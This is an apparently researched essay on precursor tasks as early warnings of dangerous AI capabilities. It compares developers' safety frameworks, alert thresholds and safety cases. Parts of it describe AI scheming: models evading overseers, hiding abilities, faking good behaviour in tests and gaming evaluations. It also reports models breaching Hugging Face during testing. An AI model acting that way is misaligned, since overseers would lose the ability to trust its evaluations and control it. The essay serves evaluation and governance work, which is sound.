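# Precursor Tasks as Early Warnings of Dangerous AI Capabilities

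## What precursor tasks are and why developers use them

A precursor task is a test that an AI model should pass some time before it becomes able to do something dangerous. Companies that build the most advanced models use these tasks as early warnings. Suppose a company fears that a future model could run a whole cyberattack on its own, from breaking into an organisation's network to finding the valuable data and getting out unnoticed. Its current model cannot do that, so the company tests it on one part of the job, such as finding weak points in a target's software. If the model fails, the company concludes that the full attack is still out of reach. If the model succeeds, the company treats the result as a warning and starts to prepare, even though the test has not shown that the model could run a full attack.

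The example fits the models of 2023 better than today's strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own during safety testing, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers apply the same method to abilities that models still lack and to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or AI research done by AI systems.

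### The parts of a warning

A precursor task starts from a threat model, which is an account of how a harm would come about, who would cause it and what stands in their way. For hacking, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed the abilities involved: discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. A developer can then write a capability evaluation for each of these, meaning a structured test of what the model is able to do. (Whether the model would be inclined to do it is a separate matter and needs separate tests.)

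The threshold capability is the level of ability at which a developer or government says a model could contribute to severe harm without new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL). To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. Since April 2026 it has also set lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which it links to significant but not severe harm.

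Some precursor tasks, called component precursors, test a skill that the threshold capability requires. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, use the term "but for" skills and give the example of a thief who needs locksmithing to open a bank vault, skill with tools to do the locksmithing, and the ability to hold a tool to gain that skill. Other tasks are only correlated indicators, whose scores have tended to rise with the threshold capability although they are not a necessary part of it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, proposed one in an early 2025 call for research, suggesting that skill at AI research could be a leading indicator of skill at research in general, because machine learning offers quick feedback, needs little physical work and has left plenty of data to train on.

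A task that only correlates with a dangerous capability can stop predicting it when developers change how they train models. Testing a component of the capability is more reliable because the component is harder to do without, provided that the threat model is right and there is no other way to cause the same harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, makes a similar distinction. "Bottleneck assessments" test a skill that experts think an attacker lacks, such as laboratory technique. "Relative capability assessments" compare a new model's scores on general benchmarks with those of a model that its developer has already judged safe.

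Next the developer picks an alert threshold, the score or judgement at which the test counts as a warning. The developer deliberately sets it below the threshold capability, and the gap in capability between the two is the safety buffer. Lead time is the time between a model line passing the precursor and reaching the threshold capability. The same buffer may give a year of lead time when progress is slow and three months when it is fast. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer too small.

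All of these quantities depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that most scores on the company's dangerous-capability tests rose by about 20% between two versions of its Gemini model released two or three months apart. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation then added roughly another 30%. By these rough figures, elicitation affected scores at least as much as the change of model did.

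A precursor test can err in two ways. A miss occurs when the test gives no warning even though the model has the threshold capability. A false alarm occurs when the test gives a warning but the model neither has the threshold capability nor is close to it. Weak elicitation can cause a miss. Refusals can also cause one, because safety training may lead a model to decline a dangerous task that it could perform. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, raised this problem in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A miss can also result from an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a web page that will not load.

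It is easy to eliminate either missed warnings or false alarms if you ignore the other. A test that every model passes will never miss a dangerous capability and will seem to give a long lead time, but it will also raise false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of how abilities appear during training, therefore measures lead time only at a controlled rate of false alarms and includes training runs in which the ability never appears. It calls indicators that haven't been tested this way "weather lore, not weather forecasting". Early dangerous-capability testing fell far short of this standard. In 2024, Phuong reported that there was very little work on estimating how long a model that fails a test will take to pass it.

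### Why developers want notice in advance

Safeguards take months to build. In 2023 Anthropic said that before releasing a model at its next level of danger, it would need, among other things, automatic detection of misuse and at least many dozens of hours of testing in which leading experts in each topic area tried to misuse the model. It would also need security good enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it by early 2025. A developer that discovers a danger only once it has arrived must either stop work or continue without safeguards, and stopping could let competitors get ahead.

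Developers also test at intervals, because thorough testing takes time and they train models in discrete sizes. A model can therefore cross a threshold between two tests, which the safety buffer is meant to prevent. Anthropic's 2023 plan was to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and to aim for a sixfold buffer. A model that narrowly failed one test would then have about two-thirds of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold at the next test.

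Models can improve after testing without any new training, so a low score may not show the limit of what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a larger gain. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies it with tools and organises its attempts. With that scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first try and 100% with several tries.

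For some dangers, a test just before release comes too late. A developer that finds a dangerous ability at that point can still prevent customers from misusing it by withholding the model. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that withholding a model does not help if it acts against its developer's wishes, because the harm could begin during training or internal use. The Hugging Face breach, which took place during testing, suggests that this concern is more than theoretical.

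### Ruling in and ruling out

Open Philanthropy says that a test rules a risk in if strong performance would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm, and rules it out if weak performance is good evidence that the model could not. Few tests do both, and developers use precursor tasks mostly to rule risks out. If a cyberattack requires finding weak points, a model that cannot find them cannot run the attack, but a model that can find them may still lack other skills the attack requires. Open Philanthropy gives the example of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the hardest of which take human experts days. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable kind of flaw, one unknown to the software's makers.

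The biological case shows how long the ladder can be. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon:

- The model first takes a hard, "Google-proof" knowledge test. Models of that time did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and the use of the internet. But knowing facts is a small part of laboratory work.
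- It then has to work out why an experimental procedure has gone wrong. Models scored well below PhD researchers in one such study (in which the humans could use tools and the models could not), and the company can relax for now.
- A later model passes that test as well. A novice might still not know what to ask it, or might lack the hand skills to act on the answer, so the company compares novices in a real laboratory, some with the model and some with only the internet.
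- The model helps them. Critics can still object that the exercises were easier than making a weapon.

At every step, it is reassuring if the model fails the task, and worrying but inconclusive if it succeeds. Righetti sketches a randomised trial that might show the danger is real. Non-experts would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, and half of them would have an AI mentor. He concedes that people would still argue over who counts as a non-expert and whether a success rate of 5% is frightening enough.

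This one-sidedness makes a pass ambiguous, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two sensible responses. Developers can put precautionary safeguards in place, or they can give the model a more demanding assessment, such as a simulation of a large part of the threat. Righetti foresees that developers will keep replacing easy tests with slightly harder ones until models pass everything available, and decision-makers will still find the evidence too thin to justify costly measures. Speaking from inside a developer in 2024, Phuong made a similar point, saying that the company's evaluations modelled the threats but were well below the point that would justify radical action.

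Ruling out a dangerous capability has its own weakness, which is the more serious of the two because the error can go unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a test gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that solves a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers may just not have found a way to make it succeed. The Frontier Model Forum is more optimistic about testing. It holds that a test can show that risk is low by showing that key bottlenecks would remain even if the model were widely shared. Much of the disagreement is about elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who are better at this than any attacker could, in principle, rule out misuse of that model. They think current testers are very unlikely to meet that condition, and the jump from 5% to 71% is a reason to take them seriously.

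A developer also infers more from a model's failure on a precursor task than from its failure on an ordinary test. The developer infers that the model lacks the threshold capability today and that no successor will reach it before the next round of testing. The first inference requires good elicitation and a sound threat model. The second requires that models gain the precursor capability long enough before the threshold capability, which no single test result can show.

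### From a 2023 proposal to company policy

The idea took its present form in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes proposed that developers look for danger before training a large new model. Developers would study weaker models, either from earlier training runs or built as experiments, for early signs of dangerous abilities. They would then try to forecast the results of the planned run and test the new model at regular intervals during training. The tests should span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could track a model's progress towards a danger threshold. The group warned that this approach could fail because some abilities emerge only at larger scale, with no sign of them in weaker models, and because people may trust the results too much.

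Company rules followed within months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, introduced the idea of a written safety policy tied to capabilities, and Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published such a policy by the end of 2025. Developers have since replaced these early versions, and both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's current framework date from April 2026.

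The rules have changed more than their underlying assumption that models acquire the easier skill first and the dangerous one noticeably later. Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption unjustifiable because models could acquire both skills together, or too close together for any test to fall between them. Researchers can use experiments or back-tests to examine whether the easier skill comes first, and early enough for a developer to finish its safeguards. A back-test checks whether an earlier precursor test would have predicted later results on the target.

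## Warning levels written into safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which threshold capabilities worry it, how it will notice a model approaching them, and what it will do then. These documents are evidence only of what a developer intends, since they are largely voluntary and a company can rewrite its own. Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company's policy was binding. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. A developer may also fail to follow its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI committed in its framework to share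 evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests.

### Google DeepMind's movable threshold

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and its warning rule has changed from a formula into a judgement. Under version 1.0, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It would design each set of early warning evaluations, with a "pass" condition, so that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning of a critical capability level (CCL). It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

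The guaranteed buffer was therefore no larger than the gap between tests. A model that narrowly failed one round could reach the CCL just as the next round began. The company would catch it then, but would have no time left to build safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 plan left some time because its buffer was larger than the gap between tests. Google DeepMind promised that if a model passed the tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected.

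In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google DeepMind replaced the pass condition with an "alert threshold" and the fixed intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly". Under the new version, the response to an alert "may involve" a hold. If the model is still quite distant from the CCL, the response could instead be more assessment.

In the current version, 3.1, from April 2026, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier than our CCLs" to flag "when a CCL may be reached before a critical capability assessment" is next due. The company carries out this assessment, its full round of dangerous-capability testing, before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It repeats the full round for later versions of the same model only if abilities have grown materially and it believes the growth could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The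 period an alert has to cover therefore depends mostly on release plans and no longer on a stated amount of compute. The threshold need not be a test score and can draw on expert assessments and other information.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and outside experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which will usually focus on safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

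There is good reason to let a company raise an alert threshold after a false alarm, because every later model will probably set off the same alarm without giving the company new information. But an alert might delay that company's own release, and the framework does not require it to publish the old threshold, the new one or the reason for the change. After such a change, an outsider who hears that a model set off no alert cannot tell whether it fell below the original threshold or only below the raised one. The alert may also stay private. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is a much later point. In version 1.0 of its framework, it was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model met the evaluation thresholds.

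Version 3.1 has no clause on pausing development. A model can be released externally only if an "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Development of a model at a CCL can continue only if its weights are adequately secured, and the company may judge security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

The same version introduced TCLs. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the details of its own setting. No TCL covers cyberattacks or manipulation. The weapons TCL and the weapons CCL both concern help to people with low to medium resources, but differ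 in the scale of the harm that would result. At either level, the company assesses the remaining risk and applies safeguards in proportion. At a CCL, it must also write a safety case, a reviewable argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to both TCLs and CCLs, but the company defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. Reaching a TCL could serve as a warning for the CCL above it, but by then the model can, by definition, already contribute to significant harm.

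### Anthropic's abandoned buffer

Anthropic started with a more exact rule and abandoned it sooner. Its 2023 policy specified tests in advance and required the sixfold buffer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of danger.

A year later Anthropic, the first developer to adopt such a policy, reviewed how well it had kept to this. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and it could not confidently predict one with its techniques, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of testing had finished three days late. The company judged the danger minimal because abilities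 were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the rule in several ways:

- Informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance replaced the sixfold buffer.
- Staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, where before they had run prespecified tests.
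- The maximum time between full assessments went from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well.
- The ability of a model to replicate and adapt on its own became a "checkpoint". Reaching it would no longer raise the required safeguards automatically, but would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

The last change made a threshold capability very similar to an alert threshold. The other changes removed fixed points that outsiders could have checked. In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current level.

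Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, dates from July. It sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but has no separate one for cyberattacks. The company distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

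The policy has no numerical alert threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, where it presents evidence on its models and says whether it believes they have crossed a threshold. Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on competitors' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. For automated research, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards. That would restore a warning level, but the company has not yet adopted one.

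### Tiers, coloured lines and estimated dates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, which trigger different responses. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the framework in 2025, report that OpenAI describes the security measures for a model at High in detail, and lists "potential safeguards" without firmly committing to them. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" but gives little detail on the security such a model would need. High can therefore serve as an early warning of Critical, but the hardest safeguards would still have to be worked out between the two. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how far apart the levels turn out to be.

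*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) uses a system of red and yellow lines that the lab developed with Concordia AI. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning by marking a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models routinely and keep monitoring them. They should deploy yellow-zone models only in a controlled way and with stronger safeguards, and should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models until they have dealt with the risk. Crossing the yellow line therefore changes how a model is safeguarded and deployed, whereas crossing the warning line at Google DeepMind leads to an analysis and a plan. The lab tested 18 models from several companies and placed none in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most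 were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical dangers.

The most concrete warning levels are in a template that binds no developer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, includes "pre-hazard thresholds" on public benchmarks. The biology thresholds use ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, and BioLP-Bench, another test of protocol skills. The hacking threshold uses a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and the AI research threshold uses a programming test. METR left the scores blank for each company to fill in, but advises setting them well below those of human experts and the best models of early 2024. On ProtocolQA, experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its GPT-4o 57.4%.

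If a model reaches any one of these scores, a stricter set of measures takes effect immediately. The company must then look for component precursors (tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous ability) that the model cannot do even with serious elicitation. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development. The first alarm can be sensitive because it mainly triggers more testing, so a false alarm does little harm. Under the template, the company also forecasts how much training compute would take its models past the thresholds, and shares those forecasts with its chief executive before that happens.

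The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also involves forecasting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document based mainly on the Code. On METR's reading, a signatory defines risk tiers for each major danger, including at least one tier beyond the abilities of its current models, and estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers. These estimates describe lead time, while the other frameworks mostly describe a buffer in capability. Researchers can later check the predicted dates.

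METR's example calls for light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before events such as giving a model new tools. The most capable released models get a full assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. An August 2025 draft gave an example of a hacking tier in which the model solves, half of the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This threshold is METR's suggestion and not part of the Code.

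| Document | What triggers the warning | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model reaches an alert threshold, based on tests, expert assessment or other information | The company, with outside experts "as needed"; a governance function approves releases at a TCL or CCL | An analysis and a response plan, usually with safeguards; the plan may move the threshold |
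| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No separate alert; the company judges whether a model has crossed a threshold capability | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A published Risk Report and the safeguards planned for that threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as assessed by Stelling and colleagues in 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical | OpenAI; the framework names no dedicated executive risk officer | Security measures at High; a halt to further development at Critical |
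| Shanghai AI Lab (2025) | A model crosses a yellow line | The laboratory, as tester, assigns the zone | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| METR, template for developers behind the frontier | A model reaches a set score on any one named benchmark | A designated team; later a committee and an outside organisation | Notice to the chief executive and an auditor; full testing at once |
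| METR, example based on the EU Code (2025) | A model reaches a risk tier, or a trigger point for tests arrives | The developer; outside assessment may inform it | The safeguards listed for that tier |

### The dispute over named tests and numbers

Most of these frameworks don't specify which test would trigger a warning, or at what score. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for setting quantitative thresholds for dangerous capability. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much help counts as meaningful. Seven scored 10% or less for committing to test at regular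 intervals, although Naver, a South Korean company, had a rule much like Google DeepMind's first one.

Companies also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI set the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in costs, while Google DeepMind left "severe" undefined. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published in August, did not include the specific capability thresholds.

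The percentages deserve some caution. Campos co-wrote both this assessment and the earlier proposal that supplied its criteria. SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a company could earn marks for a precise threshold set far too high. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored. But the central finding does not depend on the scoring, since anyone can check that the numbers are missing.

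Vague thresholds matter more now that the law refers to these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a company has promised to act at an unspecified level of "uplift", it would be hard to prove that it broke that promise.

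Developers reply that the science is too young for anything firmer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why the industry settled on capability thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce a risky model with less compute. The most direct measure would be a limit on risk, such as aviation's accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators can set such a limit because they have data on past failures, but frontier AI has no comparable record. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Forum lists as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed one.

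Anthropic argues from experience that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be triggered by models well short of dangerous. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In its current policy, it writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether models have passed a threshold. Google DeepMind also warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

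This is a good argument against holding a company in 2026 to a score it picked in 2023. It is a weaker argument against asking the company only to write down, before each round of testing, which results would count as an alert, and to publish that afterwards with any changes. METR's template includes something close to this. Under it, the company publishes an early warning threshold, a score below which it is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and a best estimate of what a model with that capability would score. The difference between the two is the safety buffer, measured in points on a named test. The company may revise both figures, but it has to log each change and justify it in public.

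Judgement also becomes less reliable as models get closer to a threshold, which is when a warning is most needed. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a conclusive test, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

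## The argument for expecting a warning, and where it can fail

Developers who rely on precursor tasks are making an argument in several steps, though their frameworks rarely write it out. Let T stand for the threshold capability, such as running a whole cyberattack, and P for a skill that T requires, such as finding weak points in software. The argument then runs:

1. A model cannot have T without P.
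2. A model that fails the precursor task lacks P.
3. A model that fails the task therefore lacks T.
4. As models improve, they gain P well before they gain T.
5. The developer tests often enough to notice P while there is still time to prepare for T.

The third line follows logically from the first two. The others are claims about the world, and if any of them is false, the warning may come too late or never.

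*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard form for the part of the argument that concerns existing models, called an inability argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs tasks so that a system unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. Testers train the system on the tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and see whether it still fails. If it does, the developer still has to show that such training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the system will not learn to do the tasks once in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up plans.

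Forecasts about future models need more support than tests of existing ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, count three assumptions behind the tests and seven behind the forecasts. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify each assumption, with outside experts checking the justifications. If a justification is inadequate, they want regulators to halt development.

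Skills also come in degrees, so the precursor task must be no harder than the version of P that T requires. An attacker can break into a badly defended network with quite basic skills, so a model that fails an expert-level test might still manage it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, therefore start from the easiest ways of causing serious harm, such as a system that lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity when attacking critical infrastructure. They reason that a system that cannot help even with the basic scenarios is unlikely to be dangerous in the harder ones. They apply this only to familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, which nobody can list beforehand, they suggest monitoring after release.

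The second line of the argument also has a hidden assumption, that a model would fail only because it lacks the skill. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that anyone who infers ability from a test score is already using some theory of what it means to be capable.

### Skills a model cannot do without

The case for a component precursor depends on the word "cannot" in the first line of the argument. Pistillo and Stix, who took the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents unfold, apply their "but for" test to scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills involved in order of closeness to the danger:

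- The system can reason about itself and can achieve goals.
- It can reason that other people are able to affect it, and that oversight measures may apply to it.
- It can reason that others have power over it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that it could pursue its own covertly.
- It can work out that discovery would make success less likely, and that it would need to evade or disempower its overseers.
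- It can act covertly, hide its abilities and fake good behaviour in tests, at first under weak oversight and later under strong oversight.
- It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Some of these links are very secure. A system that cannot grasp that others can affect it cannot reason about escaping their control, because the idea of control includes the idea of being affected. But a secure link does not guarantee useful notice, since a system might go from "they can stop me" to "I should avoid being stopped" almost at once. The skills at the start of the list may instead give a warning too early, because a model may acquire them years before it could scheme.

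In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that developers replace vague thresholds, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, with a standard list of these components. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would maintain the list, and developers would tie their safeguards to it. He considers the objections that experts understand AI abilities too poorly to agree on such a list, and that models will have changed by the time ISO finishes a standard, which usually takes about three years. He suggests starting with whatever experts already agree on and going first through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which can move faster.

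A shared list deals with the delay better than with the lack of understanding. Experts can wrongly agree that a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, and a shared list would then lead every developer to make the same mistake. A list would still help developers, because outsiders could see which skills a company had claimed were necessary and look for counterexamples.

A correlated indicator involves no such claim. It is easier to use because developers don't need a detailed account of how an attack would unfold, but a low score only makes T less likely and never rules it out. In practice the two kinds of evidence often appear together. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) recommends drawing a graph of capabilities before choosing tasks, and the arrows in that graph can stand for either dependencies or weaker influences.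 Developers can rule out a threat because a skill is missing only if the threat depends on that skill.

### When something else supplies the skill

A model may not need every skill that a job requires, because a tool, a human partner or a helpful document may supply what it lacks. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) argues that poor scores on its hacking tests rule out one threshold capability, automating whole cyberattacks, but not another, giving dangerous help to human attackers. The attackers could handle the parts of an attack that the model could not, or use the model's help in phases that the tests did not cover.

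Google DeepMind relied on necessary skills in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, so evidence that Gemini lacked either one would have been enough to support the safety case.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the objections six outside reviewers raised to this. A model with no situational awareness might find the information in its context window, the text available to it while working, if an engineer had pasted in security documents or a description of the network. A model with the right access might also need little stealth. Their main example of damage done without concealment is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty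 update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that in 2012 released faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. By their own definition, financial harm is severe only from $1 billion, which excludes Knight Capital. Both events were also accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument was about a model that deliberately conceals its actions. Such a model would still have to choose a damaging change and get it past whoever approves changes. But a single approved change did enormous damage in the CrowdStrike case, so a model could need far less stealth than the most skilled humans have, and could have enough while failing Google DeepMind's tests.

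The company had noted another route, in which a model is so good at coding or hacking that human reviewers cannot follow its work, and so it has little need to hide. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which restates the safety case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, lists the objection about situational awareness and expects any future version of the case to drop the inability argument.

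Claims that a precursor task is necessary are easier to defend when the threat is a human attacker, because security experts know a lot about what attackers find difficult. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify such claims for AI systems acting on their own, since an AI system might reach the same end by a path no human would take. But they accept that some capabilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

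### When training changes the pattern

Correlations between skills come partly from how developers train their models. If a company trains on a broad mixture of text and code, general knowledge and hacking skill may rise together for several model generations, and a general benchmark will seem to track the danger. If the company then adds a lot of practice on hacking tasks, hacking skill could jump while the benchmark score hardly moves, and the model would not cross a warning threshold based on the old pattern.

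*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* includes experiments on small image-recognition networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to generalise to new ones. In ordinary runs, the overall size of a network's weights signalled this change in advance. In other runs, the training procedure held the weights at a size where ordinary networks never generalised, but these networks generalised anyway, and the median warning time fell to zero. The paper concludes that a monitor tuned to one training setup "goes blind exactly when the recipe changes". These networks are tiny compared with commercial models, but developers of commercial models also change their methods from one generation to the next.

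Changes in training can also make a component precursor unreliable, usually by causing false alarms. In the same work, small language models had to learn the simple skill of attending to the previous word before they could learn to copy repeated patterns. When the task rewarded this skill independently of copying, all ten models that had no way of learning to copy still acquired it, and each triggered a false alarm. The skill was still necessary for copying, but it no longer indicated that a model would soon learn to copy.

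### Three possible gaps

If P is necessary for T and the test measures P well, T cannot arrive before P, but we can't infer how long after P it will arrive. Barnett and Thiergart describe three possibilities in their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do.

In the case developers hope for, a model passes the precursor task long before any model has the threshold capability. A scheduled test detects this, and the company finishes its safeguards in time. In a less fortunate case, the precursor skill still comes first, but the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, so neither skill shows up in one round and both show up in the next. More frequent testing would solve this.

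In the remaining case, a single cause produces both skills at once, so there is no gap between them. For instance, a new training method might make a model much better at keeping track of long tasks, which would let it both find weak points and turn them into a complete attack. Better elicitation can have the same effect without new training if testers discover a technique that raises performance on the precursor and the target together. More frequent testing does not help here, because no model ever has the precursor skill without the target skill.

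Barnett and Thiergart show that the argument permits all three, but not how likely each one is, which is a question for experiments.

Thin testing near the threshold creates a further delay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place all tests and AI systems on one scale of danger from 0 to 10, set the threshold at 5, and assume that a system never passes a test above its true level. If the detection rate is modest but even along the scale, testers still have not noticed the crossing just under 10% of the time when systems reach level 10. If detection is poor above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the figure rises to 40%. It passes 80% if the threshold lies in the poorly tested range.

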